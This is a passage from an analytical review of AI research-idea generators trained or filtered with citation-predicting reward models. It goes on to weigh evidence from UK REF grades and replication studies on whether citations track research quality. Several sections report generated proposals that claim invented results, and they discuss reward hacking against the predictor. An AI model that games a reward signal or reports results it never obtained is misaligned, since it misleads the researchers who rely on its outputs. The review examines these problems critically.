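These are good results, but the test is easier than it looks. Very highly cited papers are rare, but Kale and colleagues sampled them almost as often as uncited papers. A rank correlation is usually higher when citation counts are spread out like this. The test papers also come from the same years as the training papers, so the reward model did not have to predict which topics would become popular after its training data ended.

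Much of the predictable difference comes from the goal (the problem a paper tackles) rather than the idea (its proposed solution). Kale and colleagues also trained much simpler models based only on which words a text contains. The best of these reached a correlation of 0.547 given both the goal and the idea, and 0.506 given only the goal. Kale and colleagues do not report how well the full reward model does from the goal alone, which would be the best check on whether it evaluates ideas at all.

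The paper's training data don't fully resolve its objection to Tong and colleagues, either. Each goal comes from one paper and is paired with only one idea, so the reward model is never trained on rival solutions to the same problem with different citation counts. It has to learn what makes a solution successful by comparing papers on different problems.

### Training the generator

The generator is also built on Qwen3-8B and was trained in two stages. During supervised tuning, it learned to reproduce each training paper's idea description when given the goal. These papers came from all five citation classes in nearly equal numbers, so the training data included both uncited and highly cited ideas.

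The next stage was reinforcement learning. The generator wrote four ideas for the same goal, and the reward model predicted one of five classes for each, worth 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 or 5 points. The points were scaled as in Scientific Thinker's training, so if one idea is high and the other three are medium, the high idea gets +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58.

Because all four ideas share a fixed goal, a popular goal raises their scores together, and subtracting the group average removes that advantage. The generator cannot gain by switching from road cracks to chatbots, although it can still add fashionable components to its method for finding cracks. The drawback is that when all four ideas fall in the same class, they get the same reward and the generator learns nothing from them. This may happen often if the reward model relies heavily on the goal. Kale and colleagues do not report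 how often it did.

### Three judges and three success rates

To evaluate the generator, Kale and colleagues gave it 7,472 goals from papers it had not trained on. Three OpenAI models compared each generated idea with the original paper's and labeled the generated one "impactful" or not. The prompt required a positive label only if the new idea's expected contribution was at least comparable to the original's, and a negative one in borderline cases. The models also received the original paper's citation class and had to apply a higher standard if it was high.

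| Judge | Before training | After supervised tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52.60% | 59.53% | 81.80% |
| GPT-4o | 32.66% | 27.30% | 50.58% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.45% | 4.80% | 19.90% |
| Majority of the three | 30.66% | 26.61% | 51.66% |

Reinforcement learning raised the ratings from all three judges by far more than sampling error could explain, but their ratings differ widely on how good the ideas are. After the full training, four in five ideas match or beat a published one according to GPT-4.1, and one in five do according to GPT-5.1, the newest judge.

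The majority vote does little to settle this because GPT-4.1 usually votes yes and GPT-5.1 usually votes no, which leaves GPT-4o with the deciding vote on most ideas. The majority figures are within about two points of GPT-4o's in every column. The apparent harm from supervised tuning, a fall from 30.66% to 26.61%, also reflects GPT-4o's votes, since the other two judges rated the tuned model above the original.

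Adding judges also helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges, so the ten gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. By the standard formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), a panel of three with the same correlation is equivalent to about 2.1 independent judges. That number could well be lower for three models from one company.

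Kale and colleagues also report a weighted score, which gives a generated idea more credit for matching a highly cited paper. A success is worth 1 point if the original paper is in the lowest citation class and 5 points if it is in the highest. They report an average of 0.763 points per goal for the final generator under the majority vote, which is too low to be possible under that definition. The final generator had 3,860 successes, and each of the lowest classes had only about 1,550 test papers, so the average would be about 0.93 even if every success had been on the least cited papers available. The reported figures would be possible if the classes had been worth 0 to 4 points, but the simple percentages are safer to use.

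### A claim of success before any experiment

Kale and colleagues publish five sets of generated ideas. One concerns face anti-spoofing, which checks that a camera is looking at a live person and not a photograph or mask. The goal is to study how vision transformers, a common type of image model, do this with color, infrared and depth images.

The untrained generator proposed processing each type of image separately and then combining the results. After reinforcement learning, the generator proposed a system called MAViT, with a "Multi-modal Input Processor", a "Multi-Modal Fusion Block", two pre-training tasks and a two-stage tuning procedure. According to the description, MAViT achieves "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets" while using far fewer labeled examples, but nobody has built MAViT and the description doesn't name the datasets.

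The generator's prompt had banned performance claims and listed words to avoid, including "novel", "superior" and "state-of-the-art". The MAViT description contains all three, while the untrained generator's idea for the same goal contains none. This one example isn't enough to show that rewarding predicted citations teaches a generator to make performance claims, and none of the other four ideas from the final generator claims a state-of-the-art result. Some of the training descriptions may also have contained such claims despite the instructions to GPT-4o-mini.

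The accompanying commentary calls the MAViT idea impactful because it is concrete and technically detailed, and doesn't mention the invented result. Kale and colleagues similarly describe the general effect of reinforcement learning as more specific modules, decision steps and engineering constraints. Specific proposals are usually more useful than vague ones, but language models can produce detail easily, and it doesn't always make sense. In an idea for classifying images from very few examples, the final generator described self-supervised training, which is supposed to work without labels, as learning to separate "labeled positives and negatives".

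### MIRAI's citation predictor

Li and Jacobson, at the MIT Media Lab, collected 2,976,125 papers, nearly everything on arXiv, and counted only citations from other arXiv papers. Their predictor uses a paper's title, abstract and publication date. A text embedding model from Nvidia first converts the title and abstract into 4,096 numbers that represent their meaning. A small neural network then predicts how many citations the paper will have after each of the first five years. Training this network takes about five minutes on a single graphics processor.

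The target is the natural logarithm of one plus the citation count. On this scale, the gap between 10 and 20 citations is about as large as the gap between 100 and 200, so a few famous papers cannot dominate training. A separate version predicts PageRank, a measure Google's founders developed for web pages. It gives more weight to citations from well-cited papers.

Li and Jacobson's test of the predictor is closer to real forecasting than that of Kale and colleagues. For papers from early 2021, they trained it only on earlier papers and on the citations those papers had received by then. Its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.6192 with the citations the 2021 papers received over five years, and 0.4686 with their PageRank. Information from after 2021 may still have leaked in, because Nvidia's embedding model dates from 2025 and its representation of a 2021 abstract may contain hints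 about which papers later became famous.

Li and Jacobson also compared MIRAI with two older language models, GPT-4o and Hermes 3, on 62,555 papers from early 2024. MIRAI's correlation with two-year citations was 0.581, compared with 0.336 for GPT-4o and 0.305 for Hermes 3. They chose these models because their training data ended before the papers appeared. This makes the test fair, but it provides little evidence about current models. In experiments by Tong and colleagues, the newer GPT-5.4 predicted citations almost as well as a model trained for the task.

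### Why MIRAI does not normalize by field

Li and Jacobson chose not to normalize citation counts by field or by year. They argue that the field labels from Semantic Scholar, their database, are too coarse and often misdescribe interdisciplinary papers, and that the predictor can learn a paper's field from its text. They don't normalize by year because every paper already has the same number of years to collect citations, and they consider averages for recent years too noisy. Instead, they include the publication date as an input.

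This is reasonable if the aim is to predict raw counts, but learning the field from the text helps the predictor give higher scores to papers from heavily cited fields, so the field still affects the score.

In the appendix, Li and Jacobson list the 20 papers from April 2025 to April 2026 that MIRAI predicts will receive the most citations. All 20 are about artificial intelligence. Most describe a newly released model, such as Qwen3, Kimi K2 or Gemini 2.5, and eight have "Technical Report" in the title. The list for PageRank is similar and also has no physics or mathematics papers.

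Many of these forecasts will probably be right, because researchers cite a model's report when they use the model. However, the forecasts weaken Li and Jacobson's argument that working from text makes predictions less influenced by the prestige of authors and journals. The predictor isn't given the authors' names, but a title containing "Gemini" identifies the company. Such reports are also poor examples for an idea generator. They are cited because many people want to use the model, and releasing such a model depends more on a large budget than on a clever proposal.

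### Choosing one idea from 32

The ideation pipeline combines an established paper with a recent one. The older paper is in the top 1% of its field by actual PageRank, among papers from 2016 to 2021. The newer one is from 2026 and is in the top 5% of the same field by MIRAI's predicted PageRank. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model, reads both abstracts and writes a title and abstract for a new study that draws on them. The pipeline produces 32 such proposals and keeps the one with the highest MIRAI score.

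Li and Jacobson chose 32 candidates as a compromise. Choosing the best of only a few hardly improves on taking the first, but with too many they expect reward hacking, in which the winner scores well because of superficial features. They don't report results for any other number, so it is unclear whether 32 is already too many.

The pipeline was tested in 300 trials with three versions. In one, MIRAI chose both the pool of new papers and the winning idea. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 made both choices. The third, a baseline, used a randomly chosen new paper and a single idea. GPT-5.4 then compared the results in pairs without being told which version produced which. It judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

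MIRAI's choices beat the baseline in 48.3% of trials and lost in 36.0%, while Claude's beat it in 69.7% and lost in 16.0%. In direct comparisons, GPT-5.4 preferred Claude's choice in 62.0% of trials and MIRAI's in 22.0%. GPT-5.4 also rated each proposal from 1 to 10 on four criteria, and the table gives the average gain over the baseline.

| Criterion | Chosen by MIRAI | Chosen by Claude |
|---|---|---|
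| Novelty | +0.01 | +0.69 |
| Technical soundness | −0.06 | +1.10 |
| Significance | +0.82 | +1.22 |
| Clarity | +0.24 | +0.86 |

Selecting for predicted citations made the ideas look more significant and slightly clearer, but no newer or sounder. This matches Thelwall and colleagues' suggestion that citations reflect significance better than rigor or originality. The gain in significance may also come partly from the prompt's definition of a significant paper as one that "matters to a substantial research community", since a predictor of citations should be good at finding topics with a large audience. Some of the gain could come from choosing the new paper, which happens before MIRAI picks among the 32 proposals, because the baseline omitted both steps.

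### Does the judge share the other model's tastes?

MIRAI's poor 62% to 22% result may simply reflect that GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku like the same kind of abstract. Li and Jacobson used a judge from a different company to reduce favoritism, but they acknowledge that language models share "aesthetic preferences" because they train on similar text with similar feedback.

Other research gives the objection some support. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that LLM judges gave higher scores to models that behave more like themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one way this can happen, in which a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. In Li and Jacobson's experiment, a flaw that both Claude and GPT-5.4 overlook would not count against a proposal at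 either stage. Using models from different companies doesn't solve this, since Hossain and colleagues found that the most accurate judges shared errors across providers too. These experiments mostly concern errors that someone can check, though, and taste in research ideas may not work the same way.

The prompts are a more direct problem. Claude was told to choose proposals by novelty, technical soundness, significance and clarity, and GPT-5.4 scored them on the same four criteria in almost the same words. MIRAI had no access to these criteria, so Claude would have had an advantage even if the two language models had nothing else in common.

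When MIRAI is the judge, it rates its own selections above Claude's in 96.3% of trials. This is almost uninformative, because it selected them for their high MIRAI scores. MIRAI also rates Claude's selections above the baseline in 79.0% of trials, which is more useful. The two models' selection criteria seem to overlap, even though one is a small network trained on citations and the other is a general chatbot.

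None of this shows whose ideas researchers would cite more, because MIRAI's performance was measured on finished studies. Li and Jacobson suggest tracking how many citations the generated abstracts receive over time, although someone would first have to do the research they describe.

### What MIRAI's ideas look like

Li and Jacobson print four of the proposals MIRAI selected, all of which report results. One applies catch22, an existing set of 22 measurements for time series, to simulations of moving proteins and reports 89% agreement with resource-intensive physical checks on 50 protein systems. Another reports reducing the spread of false statements in AI research agents by 35–48%. These numbers are fictional, because Claude was prompted to follow the conventions of a published abstract and summarize the "key contribution or result". MIRAI then scored the abstracts as if the results were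 real, so an idea could win partly because Claude invented a better outcome for it.

The proposal about research agents also relies on a loose analogy that can sound convincing. It treats an agent's mistakes as "hallucination saddle points". In optimization, a saddle point is a place where a function's slope is zero although lower values lie nearby, and small random nudges help an algorithm escape. But an agent's research plan is text, and the abstract doesn't define a function over plans that could have a slope. It still claims a mathematical guarantee about how quickly the method escapes. A method such as randomly changing the plan when an agent gets stuck might be useful, but the abstract gives no reason to expect the guarantee to hold.

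### Differences from Scientific Thinker

Besides fixing the goal, Kale and colleagues replaced the tournament with a score for each idea. Four equally useless ideas would probably fall into the same class, so the generator would learn nothing from them, which is better than learning from noise.

They lack a control for the citations, like the second thinker that Tong and colleagues trained with an ordinary reward model. Without one, we can't tell how much of the rise from 30.66% to 51.66% came from citation data. A reward model that simply preferred detailed proposals might have produced much of it.

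MIRAI instead has better labels, because every paper gets the same fixed period to collect citations. Its generator never trains on the scores, so it cannot gradually learn to exploit the predictor. The scores affect the output only through the choice among 32 candidates.

Li and Jacobson also tested a version with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the selector, a control that Kale and colleagues lack. This ordinary language model did better than the citation predictor, the opposite of what Tong and colleagues found. The comparisons differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the disagreement is that Claude Haiku 4.5 is much more capable than the small model Tong and colleagues used as their untrained reward model. In both cases, "better" means that other language models preferred the ideas, and neither group asked a researcher in the relevant field to read them.

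## Citations compared with expert judgment in UK research assessment

Language models judged the ideas in all three projects, so those tests cannot show whether ideas with more predicted citations are better by expert standards. Published papers allow a more direct check because experts have graded many of them and their citation counts are public.

Probably the largest set of such grades comes from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which the UK's funding bodies ask panels of academics to grade the research that universities submit. The funding bodies use the results to allocate about £2 billion a year. The two exercises relevant here are REF 2014 and REF 2021, the second of which had its results published in May 2022.

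### How the panels grade research

In the 2021 exercise, over 1,000 experts on 34 subject panels graded 185,594 pieces of work, mostly journal articles, for "originality, significance and rigour". Grades ran from one star ("recognised nationally") to four stars ("world-leading"). Two experts scored each piece independently and then agreed on a score. The panel discussed the scores, and the organizers compared score distributions across panels to keep standards similar.

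These grades are careful but not perfect. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) estimate in *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* that each expert had about 370 pieces to score in around a year, which left little time for close reading. Some experts also had to grade work outside their specialty. For example, the panel covering library and information science had no bibliometrician.

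### Agreement on single articles

After the 2014 exercise, an independent review called *The Metric Tide* (2015) considered whether metrics could replace the panels. Its analysts compared the grades of 149,670 pieces of work with 15 metrics, including citation counts. Wired-Gov's *Metrics cannot replace peer review in the next REF* reports that the correlations were weak, and even weaker for recent work. The review concluded that no metric could yet replace the panels like for like.

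Across all fields, the grades of articles from 2008, the oldest in that exercise, had a correlation of about 0.2 with raw citation counts and 0.3 with a field-normalized measure. Thelwall and colleagues pointed out that one of the field-level correlations came from only 15 articles, and that the analysis counted an article several times if coauthors at different universities each submitted it. Such articles tend to be both better and more cited, which could distort the correlation.

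Thelwall and colleagues then did a larger study with the 2021 grades, which the funding bodies let them see before deleting them for legal reasons. They used articles from 2014 to 2018, so that each had at least two years to collect citations, and removed duplicates within each panel. This left 87,739 articles. They calculated a field-normalized citation score for each one:

score = ln(1 + c) / (average of ln(1 + c) for papers from the same field and year)

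Here c is the article's citation count, and the natural logarithm, ln, keeps a few famous papers from dominating, as it does in MIRAI's predictor. Suppose the average logarithm in a field is 2. An article with 19 citations scores 3.0/2, or 1.5, and an article with 399 citations scores 6.0/2, or 3. The second article has 21 times as many citations but only twice the score.

The Spearman correlation between this score and the grade was positive in all 34 subjects, but it ranged from 0.02 to 0.57. Correlations were highest in physics, chemistry, biology and medicine and lowest in the arts and humanities, while engineering and the social sciences tended to fall in between. The correlation was 0.57 in chemistry and 0.35 in mathematics. Giving articles five years to collect citations, instead of two, made little difference.

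The figures also depend on how the researchers define a field. When they grouped articles by the categories of Scopus, a citation database, instead of by REF panel, the correlation for chemistry fell to 0.42. The correlation for mathematics changed much less, to 0.31.

By the conversion used earlier for rank correlations, a correlation of 0.57 in chemistry means that experts would prefer the more cited of two random articles about 70% of the time, and 0.35 in mathematics means they would do so about 62% of the time. The judge built by Tong and colleagues predicted citations better in mathematics than in physics or computer science, but even a perfect predictor of citations would pick the paper that experts rate lower in more than a third of random mathematics pairs. A perfect predictor would probably do better on pairs with wide citation gaps, like those in the judge's training data, but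 a judge can still predict citations accurately without being as accurate at recognizing good mathematics.

### The most cited articles

Very high citation counts don't guarantee quality either. Thelwall and colleagues looked at the 25 articles with the highest citation scores in each subject and found no subject in which all 25 had four stars (world-leading). Seven subjects came close, but in most of the others they judged that an extremely highly cited article was probably not world-leading.

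They also plotted average grades against citation scores and found roughly straight lines. Because the scores are logarithmic, a straight line means that each additional citation is associated with a smaller rise in grade. If papers with 100 citations average half a star more than papers with 10, another half star would require about 1,000 citations. Raising an idea generator's predicted citations from high to extremely high should therefore improve quality only slightly, even if the relationship holds under optimization.

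These correlations may understate how well citations separate good from bad research in general, because universities submit their best work. About half of the articles received three stars and another third received four, and correlations are usually lower when the items compared are similar in quality. However, the ideas that a generator's reward has to rank are probably similar in quality too, so the correlation among good papers may be more relevant.

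### Why whole departments agree better

Many earlier studies of British assessments found correlations of around 0.7 between citations and expert grades, and some found 0.9. In *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK REF*, Traag and Waltman (2018) argue that these studies found higher correlations than *The Metric Tide* largely because they compared whole departments instead of single articles.

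Traag and Waltman tested this with the 2014 results. For each department, they compared the percentage of its work rated four stars with the percentage that was among the most cited 10% of papers in the same field and year. They then repeated the comparison using total numbers instead of percentages. The table gives the Pearson correlations for some of the 36 fields.

| Field | Department percentages | Department totals |
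|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Physics | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Chemistry | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Biological sciences | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Computer science | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Mathematics | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Classics | 0.21 | 0.49 |

The percentages agree more closely than the results for single articles because errors cancel out. An excellent paper may have few citations and a mediocre one may have many, but a department with dozens of papers will have some of both.

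This effect can be strong. Suppose, as a simple model, that a department's general strength explains 30% of the variation in its papers' grades and 30% of the variation in their citation scores, and that the other 70% of each is independent luck. The correlation between grades and citation scores is then 0.30 for single papers. If we average 20 papers from each department, the variation due to luck falls from 70 to 3.5, while the variation due to department strength stays at 30. The correlation rises to 30/(30 + 3.5), or about 0.90, although citations are no better at identifying a good paper.

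Smolinsky, Sage and colleagues (2020), in *Citations versus expert opinions*, give a real example from calculus teaching. One of them gave students a test on paper and another on a computer, and the scores had a correlation of just over 0.6. Many students did well on one test and badly on the other. But when he grouped the students into ten-point bands and averaged each band, the correlation rose above 0.97. The nearly straight lines that Thelwall and colleagues found also come from averages, each covering at least 25 articles, so they hide the same kind of disagreement.

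Totals agree even better than percentages because large departments tend to score higher on both measures. Traag and Waltman multiplied two independent sets of random numbers by department size and got a correlation of 0.7 to 0.8. The 0.96 correlation for mathematics is therefore very weak evidence that citations identify good mathematics. Mryglod, Kenna and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of a citation-based indicator and peer review*, found the same pattern in the 2008 exercise. Correlations for averages ranged from 0.34 to 0.60, while those for totals were above 0.95 in the hard sciences.

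### Which figure applies to a reward

Traag and Waltman think department-level figures are the right ones for the REF, because the REF exists to assess and fund institutions. They also say that the low agreement on single papers is a reason not to replace peer review with metrics when judging them individually. *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (2018), about Italy's national assessments, likewise defends testing agreement article by article when deciding whether metrics can replace reviewers for individual articles.

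An idea generator's reward scores a single idea, so the lower figures apply. MIRAI, for example, picks one proposal out of 32, and errors in the other 31 scores don't offset an error in the winner's score.

When a generator is trained by reinforcement learning on thousands of scored ideas, random errors in the reward should largely cancel, just as they do across a department's papers. Systematic errors don't cancel, so if papers on crowded topics get extra citations regardless of quality, the generator will learn that pattern.

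Strong departments have good researchers, money and a reputation, all of which can raise both grades and citations. Average grades and average citations can therefore correlate across departments even if citations barely distinguish good papers from bad ones within each department. A generator has to learn from differences between ideas, so knowing which departments are strong doesn't help it.

Even for whole departments, citations can give very different results from expert grades. In physics, where the two agree better than in most fields, switching from grades to citations would change the typical department's share of four-star work by only about 3 percentage points. But Traag and Waltman calculate that Oxford would have 22% fewer four-star papers in physics and Aberystwyth would have 255% more. Thelwall and colleagues found that citation-based grading tends to disadvantage high-quality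 departments in almost every field, with chemistry the main exception. Strong departments still get the highest citation scores, but the scores understate how far ahead they are.

The computer science figure is especially relevant to Kale and colleagues, who trained only on computer science papers. A correlation of 0.49 is low for departments, and under the simple model above it would probably be lower for single papers. Missing data may explain some of the disagreement, because the database Traag and Waltman used covered only 61% of the computer science work that universities submitted.

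### Experts outside the UK exercise

Other expert judgments also agree only weakly with citations. Between 1993 and 2004, editors of the American Mathematical Society's review database chose especially important articles and books for "featured reviews". Fewer than 0.13% of the reviewed articles received one. The editors chose soon after publication, before citations could influence them, so this is a cleaner test than the REF. Smolinsky and colleagues compared the featured articles with the most cited ones and concluded that peer review and citations give "largely independent determinations" of which articles are outstanding.

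Smolinsky and colleagues argue that mathematicians have fewer reasons to cite a paper than researchers in other fields do. If irrelevant reasons for citing were the main problem, mathematics should be one of the fields where citations agree best with expert judgment, but the agreement there is weak.

F1000, a service for biology and medicine, asked several thousand experts to recommend papers they found interesting. Smolinsky and colleagues reanalyzed data that Waltman and Costas had collected on 1.7 million papers, of which 38,327 had a recommendation. About 26% of the most cited 1% of papers had one, around 12 times the 2.2% rate for all papers. However, 88% of recommended papers were outside the top 1%.

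The mismatch between citations and expert recommendations is weaker evidence against citations than it looks. The experts chose what to read, so a missing recommendation may only mean that none of them came across the paper. Bornmann (2014), in *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review*, found that papers with better recommendation scores were more likely to be highly cited. Citations and recommendations are clearly related, but they would produce very different lists of the best papers.

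### Expert grades are noisy too

A natural defense of citations is that experts also disagree with one another. No indicator can closely match grades that would change if different people did the grading. If the experts' errors are random, we can estimate what the correlation would be without them:

corrected correlation = r / √(reliability)

Dividing the observed correlation between citations and expert grades by the square root of the grades' reliability corrects for inconsistency among experts. Reliability is the correlation between two independent gradings of the same papers. With an observed correlation of 0.40 and a reliability of 0.50, the corrected correlation is 0.40/0.71, or 0.57. Part of the disagreement between citations and expert grades therefore comes from inconsistency among the experts.

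Nobody has measured the reliability of REF grades, because the panels don't grade everything twice. Agreement is low in journal reviewing, where Bornmann cites a meta-analysis of 48 studies that found an average agreement between reviewers of 0.34. By the standard formula, the average of two such reviewers' scores has a reliability of 2 × 0.34/(1 + 0.34), or 0.51. The REF also uses two readers, so 0.50 is a reasonable guess for its grades, although discussion within the panel may raise it. Correcting for a reliability of 0.50 would increase the correlation from 0.57 to 0.81 in chemistry and from 0.35 to 0.49 in mathematics.

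There is also evidence of noisy reviewing in machine learning. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the experiment, reported in 2021 that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. They also found that the scores of accepted papers did not correlate with later citations, but those of rejected papers did. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not the best ones.

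In *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level*, Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo (2020) used 4,560 papers from Italy's research assessment that two reviewers had scored independently on a scale from 3 to 30. They predicted one reviewer's score from the other's and, separately, from citations. For single papers, the typical error was about 3 points with either predictor.

This is a good argument against treating one reviewer's opinion as the truth, but it doesn't show that citations are a good measure, because two poor predictors would also have similar errors. When Traag and colleagues compared university averages in physics, the second set of reviewers had a typical error of 1 point, compared with 1.9 for citations. Physics supplied most of the training pairs for Tong and colleagues' judge.

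### What the correction leaves out

The correction for noise works only if experts' errors are unrelated to citations. In 11 of the 34 panels in the 2021 exercise, experts who disagreed about a paper could look at its citation data. This would inflate the agreement between grades and citations, and the correction would inflate it further. Pride and Knoth (2018), in *Peer review and citation data in predicting university rankings, a large-scale analysis*, compared departments in the 2014 exercise and found slightly stronger correlations in the panels that used citation data, which suggests a small effect of this kind. Experts on the other panels may also have known which papers were famous.

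The corrected figure also estimates how well citations match the average opinion many experts would reach. If experts in a field share a bias, averaging more of their opinions won't remove it. Traag and Waltman point out that without a third measure of quality, nobody can tell whether grades or citations are more accurate.

Some bibliometricians consider citations a better standard than expert judgment. Abramo has argued that the purpose of a publication is to affect later science, so quality and impact should mean the same thing. In *Peer review vs bibliometrics*, Abramo, D'Angelo and Reale (2019) compared reviewers' judgments with early citations as predictors of long-term citations, and found that early citations were the better predictor in every area of research they examined. This result favors citations only if long-term citations are what we want. It doesn't show whether the reviewers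 had noticed flaws that later authors ignored.

Idea generators are rewarded for predicted citations, not actual ones. A model's predictions could match quality better than real citations do if the part of a citation count it cannot predict is mostly luck, or worse if that part mostly reflects how well the researchers carried out the study. The correlations in this section are therefore a rough guide to how well the reward matches quality, not an upper limit.

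### Which parts of quality citations follow

REF grades combine originality, significance and rigor in one number, so the correlations cannot show which of these qualities citations reflect. The grading criteria offer a clue. For the panels covering mainly the social sciences, signs of four-star work include being "a primary or essential point of reference" and having a formative influence on a field's agenda. Papers with these qualities are cited almost by definition. Another sign is an exceptionally rigorous research design, which may or may not lead later authors to cite the paper.

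Citations probably track significance to other researchers best, and the evidence of a poor match is clearest for rigor. In their study of bias, Thelwall and colleagues cite work on four psychology journals and on dementia research. In that work, most details of how papers reported their methods had almost no correlation with citation counts. This is only indirect evidence about rigor, because a paper can describe its methods badly and still use good ones.

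In 2022 Michael Dougherty and Zachary Horne reported a much larger test, using about 45,000 articles in the behavioral and brain sciences. They checked whether the numbers reported for each statistical test were consistent with one another and how strong the evidence was, and looked at a smaller set of replication attempts. Citation counts predicted these measures weakly and inconsistently, and sometimes higher counts were associated with lower quality.

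Citations also miss much of a paper's significance outside research. The REF's health panels give credit for work that could improve care or policy, but a doctor who changes a treatment after reading a paper doesn't usually publish anything that cites it.

There is less evidence on originality. Thelwall and colleagues cite research suggesting that highly original work tends to appear in journals with lower impact factors (average citations per paper), and papers in less prominent journals are less likely to be noticed. Abramo and colleagues quote a review of this literature in which Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters conclude that citations reflect scientific impact and relevance, with important limitations, but that there is "no evidence" that they reflect the other key dimensions of quality.

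## Citations of studies that failed to replicate or were retracted

Replication is a more independent check than expert grades because it uses new data. A panel may admire a striking result for the same reasons as the people who cite it. Psychologists, economists and other social scientists have now tried to replicate hundreds of published findings. In the best-known comparison, the findings that held up had fewer citations than those that didn't, the opposite of what we would expect if citations tracked truth.

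### A gap of 153 citations

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, used three large projects that tried to replicate experiments from leading journals. One covered psychology, one economics, and one the social science papers in *Nature* and *Science*. Each team started from all the experimental papers that a set of journals had published in a given period, so that no one could single out doubtful ones. A finding counted as replicated if the new study found an effect in the same direction with a p-value of 0.05 or lower, meaning that a result at least that strong would occur at most 5% of the time if there were no real effect.

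The analysis covers 80 papers: 41 from psychology, 18 from economics and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. Before anyone knew the replication results, experts bet in prediction markets on whether each paper's finding would replicate. Half of the 80 papers failed to replicate.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy counted each paper's citations on Google Scholar up to the end of 2019. Comparing papers within the same replication project, they estimated that those that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. UC San Diego's press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, describes the papers that replicated as "cited 153 times less", and the paper uses similar words, but the figure is a difference in citations, not a ratio.

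Papers that the betting experts thought less likely to replicate also had more citations, and the experts' bets predicted the replication outcomes well. Papers whose replications found an effect as large as the original had about 85 fewer citations than papers whose replications found no effect, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The average gap of 16 citations a year probably comes mostly from the 21 papers in *Nature* and *Science*, eight of which failed to replicate. In 2016, recent papers in those two journals were collecting around 40 citations a year, compared with 3 to 6 in the three psychology journals. The estimated gap was also largest for *Nature* and *Science*, although the differences between projects were not statistically significant. Citation counts are so skewed that a few famous failures could account for a good part of the gap. The result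 held in dozens of alternative versions of the regression, but most of them use the same papers.

The direction of the gap depends on comparing papers within each project. When Serra-Garcia and Gneezy pool all the projects without adjustment, higher p-values in the replication go with slightly fewer citations, so the failed studies are cited slightly less. This is probably because papers in *Nature* and *Science* are cited far more than psychology papers and also replicated more often (62% against 39%).

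Giving more weight to citations from influential papers, as the PageRank version of MIRAI roughly does, probably wouldn't fix the problem. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy looked at the 20,252 papers that cited the 80 original studies. Papers citing a study that failed to replicate averaged 25.6 citations, and papers citing one that replicated averaged 23.7, which is no real difference. Papers citing studies that replicated were 6.1 percentage points more likely to appear in a journal listed in a major citation database, but weighting by the citing paper's own citations would miss this small advantage.

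### Interesting results and easier review

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that unreliable papers get into top journals, even though experts can spot them, because reviewers and editors accept weaker evidence for interesting results. Those results then attract citations but are more likely to be wrong.

A toy example shows how this could produce the gap. Suppose reviewers score each submission from 1 to 3 on both interest and reliability, the two scores are unrelated, and the journal accepts papers that total at least 5. Every published paper then scores 3 on both, or 3 on one and 2 on the other. If these three combinations are equally common, papers that score 3 for interest average 2.5 for reliability, while those that score 2 for interest all score 3 for reliability. Interest and reliability are therefore negatively related among published papers, though not among submissions.

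If this explanation is right, selective journals create the gap, and it may not exist in research generally. Tong and colleagues and Li and Jacobson train their idea generators on arXiv papers, which can be posted without passing peer review. Highly cited papers there may be no less reliable than the rest, even though highly cited papers in *Science* are.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that they cannot test this explanation, because they did not see the papers that journals rejected and cannot tell from their data what caused an acceptance. They also describe a second explanation, from the book *Science Fictions*, in which researchers under pressure to publish exaggerate their findings, the press covers the exaggerated version, and the coverage brings citations. Both explanations could be true.

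They also note that each project usually repeated only one of a paper's experiments. In the economics project, this was the first result in the paper, even if it was not the main point. The replication result is therefore a noisy measure of whether the whole paper is reliable.

### Samples with little or no relation

Psychology on its own shows no clear citation gap. Using the same psychology project, Yang, Youyou and Uzzi (2020) reported in *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings* that papers which failed to replicate circulate through the literature as quickly as those that replicated. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy agree that the citation difference in that project is small and not statistically significant.

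Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, found that citations have a weak and inconsistent link to research quality, and that this holds for replication too. They used 190 replication attempts from eight sources, including the psychology project and three rounds of "Many Labs" studies, in which many laboratories repeat the same experiments. Only 80 of the attempts (42.1%) succeeded. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, which simulates different policies for deciding what to replicate, also reports that citations do not predict replicability in psychology.

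A much larger study reaches the same conclusion by a less direct method. *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023) estimated the replicability of more than 14,000 papers with a machine learning model that reads the text. Citations were unrelated to estimated replicability, and papers with more media attention were more likely to fail to replicate. The media result fits the exaggeration explanation. But nobody replicated most of these papers, so both findings depend on the model's accuracy. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (Mottelson and Kontogiorgos, 2023) criticized the model because its training data of 388 studies contained duplicates and its predictions correlated with features that don't affect replicability, such as language style. Citation predictors could have the same weakness.

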